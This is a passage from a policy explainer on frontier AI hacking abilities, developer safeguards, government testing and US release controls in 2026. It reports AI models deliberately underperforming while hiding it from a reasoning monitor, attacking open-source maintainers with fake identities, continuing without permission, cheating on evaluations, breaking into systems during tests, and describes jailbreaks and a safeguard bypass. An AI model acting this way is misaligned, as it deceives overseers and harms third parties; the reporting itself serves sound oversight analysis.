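OpenAI had to guard against two dangers, namely people who would use Astra for attacks and harmful actions by Astra that nobody had asked for. It added or strengthened several safeguards:

- Training to refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick the model with jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts in one test and Sol refused 59%, but many of those attempts had been designed to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol was at a disadvantage.
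- Filters that read conversations and track patterns inside the model, and block dangerous answers.
- Stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers risky.
- A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task when the model exceeds its instructions.
- Encryption of Astra's saved weights, stronger isolation, and alignment tests (checks that the model behaves as intended) before wider use inside OpenAI.

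OpenAI also hired four private companies to attack these safeguards, and gave them more information about what was being blocked than an ordinary user would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. The company says it has addressed these but expects others exist.

The monitor has weaknesses. It runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and almost all of Sol's.

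OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such underperformance reliably. This makes low scores harder to trust, including the scores behind OpenAI's judgement that Astra was below High at improving AI systems. There is no evidence that Astra held back on those tests without being told to. Astra's cyber rating is not undermined, because a model can't get a high score by holding back.

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, first to a limited number of organisations in its trusted-access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access within days. OpenAI withheld the riskiest cyber functions from most users. In its tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% for the version intended for vetted defenders.

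The delay lasted less than four weeks from the first warning. OpenAI said the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company also acknowledged the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses.

### Three decisions at Anthropic

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public altogether. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, explained that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent cyber misuse and precise enough not to obstruct defenders. The company said it had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. It expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without these safeguards.

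One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The advantage over a plain refusal is that a defender wrongly flagged as an attacker still gets an answer from the weaker model. But the safeguards protect against attackers only when they detect the attackers' requests, which attackers can try to disguise. The attackers whom Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had done this by splitting their work into harmless-looking pieces.

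Anthropic had not published a measurable standard in advance, so outsiders couldn't tell from the timing whether it had been close to finishing its safeguards on 2 June or had decided that a less demanding standard was good enough.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had already released one powerful model with filters, but decided that they weren't good enough for the next ones.

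OpenAI took a middle approach with Astra, releasing the model to the public but limiting its exploit-writing abilities to a smaller group. This let people use Astra for ordinary work sooner than Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview would have, but anyone who got past Astra's refusals and filters could potentially use the abilities OpenAI had held back. With Mythos Preview, an attacker would first have had to gain access to the model.

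### Can the companies judge their own models?

In all of these cases, the company that would earn money from a release also defined the danger, ran most of the tests and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. Without lying, a developer under pressure from competitors could choose an easier test, interpret a borderline result generously or accept weaker safeguards. Standards as loose as "sufficiently minimize" make these choices hard to challenge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards, even at the High level.

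A company also chooses which results to emphasise. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol, but omitted some less flattering findings by independent testers. In simulations, Astra had tried to attack open-source maintainers and created fake identities. It had sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Socket sells security products, so it has reasons to publicise such risks, but the findings come from OpenAI's system card.

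OpenAI's favourable results need to be interpreted with similar care. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems to get the answer. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI clarified that the absence of failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

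OpenAI and Anthropic have both made decisions that went against their immediate commercial interest. OpenAI delayed Astra, gave it the most serious rating available and published evidence that its monitoring had become less reliable. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview. A reputation for dangerously capable models can also be good for business, which is one reason sceptics doubted Anthropic's claims in April. But OpenAI would not have needed to hold back its largest training run just for publicity.

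Both companies have also called for, or accepted, more outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports independent assessments and stronger public institutions that can test models before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, but admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

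In October Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with four organizations to serve as embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

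Such access addresses part of the problem, because people who don't answer to the company can examine its evidence and publicly disagree. It matters most for safeguards, because without it only insiders can see how well the monitoring works, whereas anyone can test a released model's abilities. But an assessor's criticism does not by itself stop a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive still decides whether to release a model, and only the board can overrule that decision.

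## What do government testers examine before a release?

Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, test frontier models for hacking ability before release. Unlike the developers, they don't earn money from a release, and they can bring in national security officials who know how real attacks work. But they see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

### What access the agencies get

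CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. According to the news site MeriTalk, it announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public still couldn't use.

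Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings. An official with classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break into networks could then judge whether a model's attack adds anything to what those services already do.

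AISI likewise describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year the two published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview.

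CAISI's announcement does not guarantee testers a minimum time with a model, and some tests are very quick. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two agencies published a joint assessment of K3 on 23 July. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so CAISI (2026) called the results preliminary and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

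OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were paused. AISI had paused them after an incident that it reported in August, and it resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had said in August that it would work with government agencies to test the model, but Astra's system card names only one outside tester of its hacking ability, the private company Irregular. CAISI may have tested Astra without publishing anything.

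### Puzzle tasks with a hidden answer

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model tries to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag). Testers give the model a goal and some standard tools. The model inspects the system, tries attacks and submits the flag if it finds it. A program can check the answer instantly, so testers can run hundreds of attempts and compare many models on the same tasks.

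AISI tests models on 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, while the hardest are meant for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Until April 2025, no model could solve any of the hardest tasks. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

AISI also uses these tasks to measure how fast models are improving. Like Lyptus Research, it measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then finds the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow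 almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

AISI timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates of human time for the rest. Only six tasks in the test would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't show how long a task would have to be before Mythos Preview started to fail.

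A puzzle task also leaves out much of what makes an attack difficult. The model knows there is a weakness to find, and it needs only one or a few skills at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons the institute began building whole networks for models to attack.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in real code

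Tests on real software avoid some of this artificiality. Some measure whether a model can find a flaw. SEC-bench Pro, for example, contains 183 confirmed flaws in the engines that run websites' code in Chrome and Firefox. The model searches the code and produces an input meant to trigger a flaw. The grading program runs the input on the vulnerable version, a version with the relevant patch and the latest version. If the input causes a fault in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one, the model has probably found the right flaw.

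Large programs can fail for many reasons, and OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably trace a fault to its cause. It therefore had another AI agent review the model's work. Puzzle tasks don't have this problem, since a flag is either right or wrong.

Other tests give the model a known flaw and measure whether it can write an exploit. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on one of these, ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while Astra later scored 100%.

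The partial credit in K3's 32% score makes the model look more dangerous than it was. K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. An attacker who can crash a browser but not control it has achieved little. The score is more useful as a warning about the next model, because K3 could already complete some of the intermediate steps.

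ExploitBench covers only the work between finding a flaw and using an exploit against a victim. A model could do well on it and still be unable to choose a target, get into its network or find anything valuable there.

### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The best known is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The model starts with access to the network, as if someone had already stolen an employee's password. It has to explore, break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and continue until it controls the whole network. AISI counts the completed steps, so it can also measure how far a failed attempt got.

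AISI and CAISI have published these results, all with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 |
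| Mythos Preview, later version | — | 6 |

K3 did only slightly better than Opus 4.6 on average, but it completed the attack once. For a criminal who can try many networks, the best attempt may matter more than the average. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range.

The early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a test range that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the result did not show whether it could attack industrial machinery. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

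The main weakness of these ranges is that nobody defends them. In a well-run company, software monitors for unusual activity, and a security team can disable a stolen account or disconnect a machine. An attacker has to avoid notice and may have to start again if detected. In The Last Ones, a model can set off any number of alarms without consequences. Irregular's tests suggest that this matters, since Astra's average success rate was 100% on short network attack tasks but 52% on tasks that involved evading detection.

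Completing a range is still good evidence that a model is dangerous to organisations that have no security team and install updates late. AISI limited its conclusion to such organisations, writing that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute also promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. Ghanem was already describing ranges with defensive tools in February 2025, but the ranges used to test Mythos Preview 14 months later had none.

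On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, developed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not build in a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public might not have been able to do the same.

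This answers one objection to the earlier ranges, that a model might only be good at finding what testers had hidden for it. But stronger controls are not the same as a security team that reacts, and "every completed run" leaves out any runs that ended early. The result came three months after Astra's release. A government test this demanding would have been most useful in August, when OpenAI was deciding how to restrict the model.

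### Do the safeguards hold?

Tests with the safeguards off show what someone could do after getting around them, but not how hard it is to get around them, so the agencies also attack the safeguards themselves. These attacks can prove that a safeguard is breakable but not that it is secure, because an attacker with more time or a better idea than the testers might still get through.

In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. Its demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, with access to tools that were not public. These details come from BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's own announcement,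 so they are likely to present the cooperation favourably.

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests. When the agencies tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

AISI also used the simulations in which Astra attacked open-source maintainers to examine what the model might do without a malicious user. Astra faced difficult security challenges, with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 simulations. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI was unsure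 whether it would have behaved the same way on the real internet.

### How much weight can the results bear?

The tests are becoming too easy. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag tasks because its models solve nearly all of them. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) makes the same point about Zero Energy. A test that every new model passes can still justify restrictions, because it proves that the model has the skill. But it can't show how much stronger one model is than another, or whether existing safeguards are enough for a new model.

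Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI caps its time estimates at 2.5 million tokens per task because without a cap the success rates are too high to calculate a trend. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its attempts ended at 100 million tokens. Runs of that length cost little, so a serious attacker could afford much longer ones.

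Chance also affects these results. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three completions to six therefore doesn't prove by itself that the later version of Mythos Preview was better, though its success on Cooling Tower makes this more likely. Some scores may also be too high, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

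The choice of test can affect the results as much as the model does. Digital Today reports that CAISI placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, based on nine benchmarks in five subject areas. On AISI's puzzle tasks, it matched a model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. A government estimating how long its defenders have to prepare could get quite different answers depending on the test.

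Outsiders can check only some of this work. CAISI has published only a fraction of its more than 40 evaluations. The published ones include evaluations of several Chinese models, among them Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be only a modest improvement over an earlier DeepSeek model. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full report could reveal unpatched flaws or classified knowledge, and companies might share less if they expected it to be published. But CAISI's agreements also give it the job of tracking international AI competition, so it has an interest in how American and Chinese models compare. Joint tests with AISI, like the one on Kimi K3, make bias less likely.

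Neither agency can stop a release by itself. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House finalised in August for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. CAISI presents cooperation as the strength of the arrangement. Its director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI", and the agency says its agreements help developers improve their products voluntarily. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent supports this view, and a developer that feared a ban might be less willing to hand over a model without safeguards. But that repair took only a day, and cooperation is a much weaker protection when the testers' findings justify a delay of several months and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

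## Can the US government delay or block a release?

CAISI can't stop a release, but in June 2026 other US officials twice kept leading models from the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing such models, but the review was voluntary and agencies were still designing it. The administration therefore relied on export law with Anthropic and on persuasion with OpenAI.

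### The executive order of 2 June

In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some tasks in Trump's new order resemble those in Biden's, though the new order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a certain threshold. It leaves the threshold to officials, who had 60 days to design classified tests and a voluntary review with these steps:

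1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

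The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, even though its own testers at CAISI already examine unreleased models. Because the tests are classified, developers can't tune their models to pass them. But they also can't work out for themselves whether a model will be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats competitors alike.

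Under the order, the 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, although AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described them as a review before public release. The public release could follow on the same day or months later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

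Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that, before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. The signed order rejects that model. Its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval, so a developer can decline a review without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service warned that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers don't take part or if the reviews are too short to find the risks.

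But the ban on licensing applies only to that section, so agencies kept their existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, with immediate effect, to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) reports that violations carried civil and criminal penalties and that the requirement would last until Commerce revised or withdrew it.

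The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic shut out everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did make the disruption caused by the order obvious. Still, an email address and payment card don't establish a customer's citizenship, and many customers had built the model into products with users of their own.

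The administration acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating an exploit for one of them.

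The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Sacks, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration.

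If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the ban kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outside experts agreed. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the ban. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is itself part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

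The government could reply that someone might improve a bypass that reveals only minor flaws today until it reveals serious ones. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak for every developer's models, including its own. But it argued that a general rule of withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would end nearly all new releases.

### Was the ban legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. Just Security says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026).

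Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second provision an odd basis for a ban on all foreign nationals, and points out that Lutnick's letter did not name any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

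A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not involve an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users only send requests and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that foreign users can extract some of Fable 5's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the rules on releases to foreigners exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

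Rozenshtein thought the government's case was at least plausible, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people develop attack tools. That would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

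Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. A week later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, which ended the ban without settling whether the department had the power to impose it.

### How the ban ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was mainly worried about unknown users.

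Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also promised, among other things, to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

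The government continued to influence access after its formal order ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could use it. On 9 July, only a small set of American organisations could use the model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol before launching the model on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. News reports described greater government control. AsiaOne wrote that only customers approved by the administration would get access, and Quartz (2026) described a government-curated list of roughly 20 partners.

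OpenAI did not think Sol had reached its Critical level. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not put together a complete attack without help. OpenAI still saw reasons for a phased release, because tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a wider release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part in the process. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

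The delay lasted 13 days, less than the 30 that the June order allows for a review, but the order gives officials no role in deciding when a model reaches the public. Altman confirmed that he and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI. A stake would give the government a financial interest in a company whose releases it reviews.

### The August framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but would not say what it contained, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day, officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

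The White House decided to give the details of its testing framework only to participating companies. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it still had not published them. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because the threshold could show foreign governments what American intelligence agencies consider dangerous. It is harder to see why the length of a review or a company's right to contest a decision should be secret. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

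Officials did not plan to include open-weight models in the framework for now, according to two people familiar with the meeting cited by 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Early review matters most for these models because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. The omission may make little difference at first, because the open-weight models that most worried testers in 2026 came from Chinese companies, which would have had little reason to volunteer them for review. It would matter more if an American company released a similarly capable open-weight model.

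### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The agreement has four points and centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball concluded that the United States was staying with self-regulation.

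On 3 December, the White House set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. This is workable if the auditors spend January getting to know the companies. But an audit can only be as strict as the standard it applies, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Auditing also serves a different purpose from the June order. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its safety promises, but has no power to delay a model that turns out to be dangerous.

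### What happens to a company that refuses?

The American measures differ greatly in legal force:

| Measure | What is binding | What is voluntary | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Agencies had to create the tests and the review | Submitting a model | The order sets no penalty, and the framework's terms are secret |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | The licence requirement, until 30 June | Nothing | Civil and criminal penalties |
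| Request about GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing that OpenAI mentioned | Limiting the release | No stated penalty |
| September accord and December deadlines | Nothing in law | Audits, safety teams and internal controls | No announced penalty |

A request can be hard to refuse even when it has no legal force. OpenAI received the request about Sol while Fable 5 was still offline. According to Sacks, Anthropic had turned down a request and then lost its best public model for more than two weeks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Soon after Trump signed the order, the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in form but has mandatory implications.

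Companies don't always do what the government asks. OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause in December after the NSA reportedly asked them to suspend their cryptography research. The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict what foreigners can get, but a developer that could verify its users' citizenship might keep serving Americans. Export controls are also of little use once a model's weights are public. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a shipment that officials can inspect.

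### Should Congress create a power to block models?

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, described the events of June as "No law. No process. No oversight." She objected that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the action against Anthropic. These critics have a strong point, because Trump's order ruled out using the new review to create a licensing system, yet ten days later his administration used a secret letter and a disputed reading of export law to require a licence for two models.

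The lack of public criteria also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The restriction on Sol two weeks later suggests the administration wasn't only punishing Anthropic, though it treated OpenAI more gently. It's impossible to tell whether the difference came from the models, the companies' willingness to cooperate or politics.

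OpenAI accepted the limit on Sol but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases, which would at least let developers plan for a review. It also supports a national safety law that would replace differing state laws. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

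Anthropic has asked for much stronger government powers, even though the government's intervention hurt it most. Days before the ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. After the ban, the company again supported such a power, but only under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

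Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Covering training as well as releases is important because a review before release can't prevent harm from a model that its developer is already using internally. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test.

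Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to serve their own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large lab can pay for testers and lawyers and withstand months of delay more easily than a new competitor can. But Amodei's rules are for frontier labs, so Anthropic would be among the first companies that had to follow them. Anthropic had also just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

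Sacks's objection applies to the existing system too. A few large companies know what the August framework contains, and their smaller competitors have to guess. A published law would give both the same information, and companies could use its known standard to challenge a decision in court. But Congress works slowly, and hacking tests that seemed difficult in April were too easy by autumn. To deal with this, the law could set the procedure and the right of appeal, and leave the technical threshold to an agency that can update it. Rozenshtein argued in June that Congress would have to pass roughly this kind of law if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off.

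## How have governments outside the United States responded?

The European Union already has a public law that lets officials restrict a frontier model, while Congress has only debated one. Most other governments have so far advised organisations or announced plans. Nearly all governments outside the United States, including the EU, depend on American companies for the strongest models, so they had to ask for access when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026.

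### What the EU requires of developers

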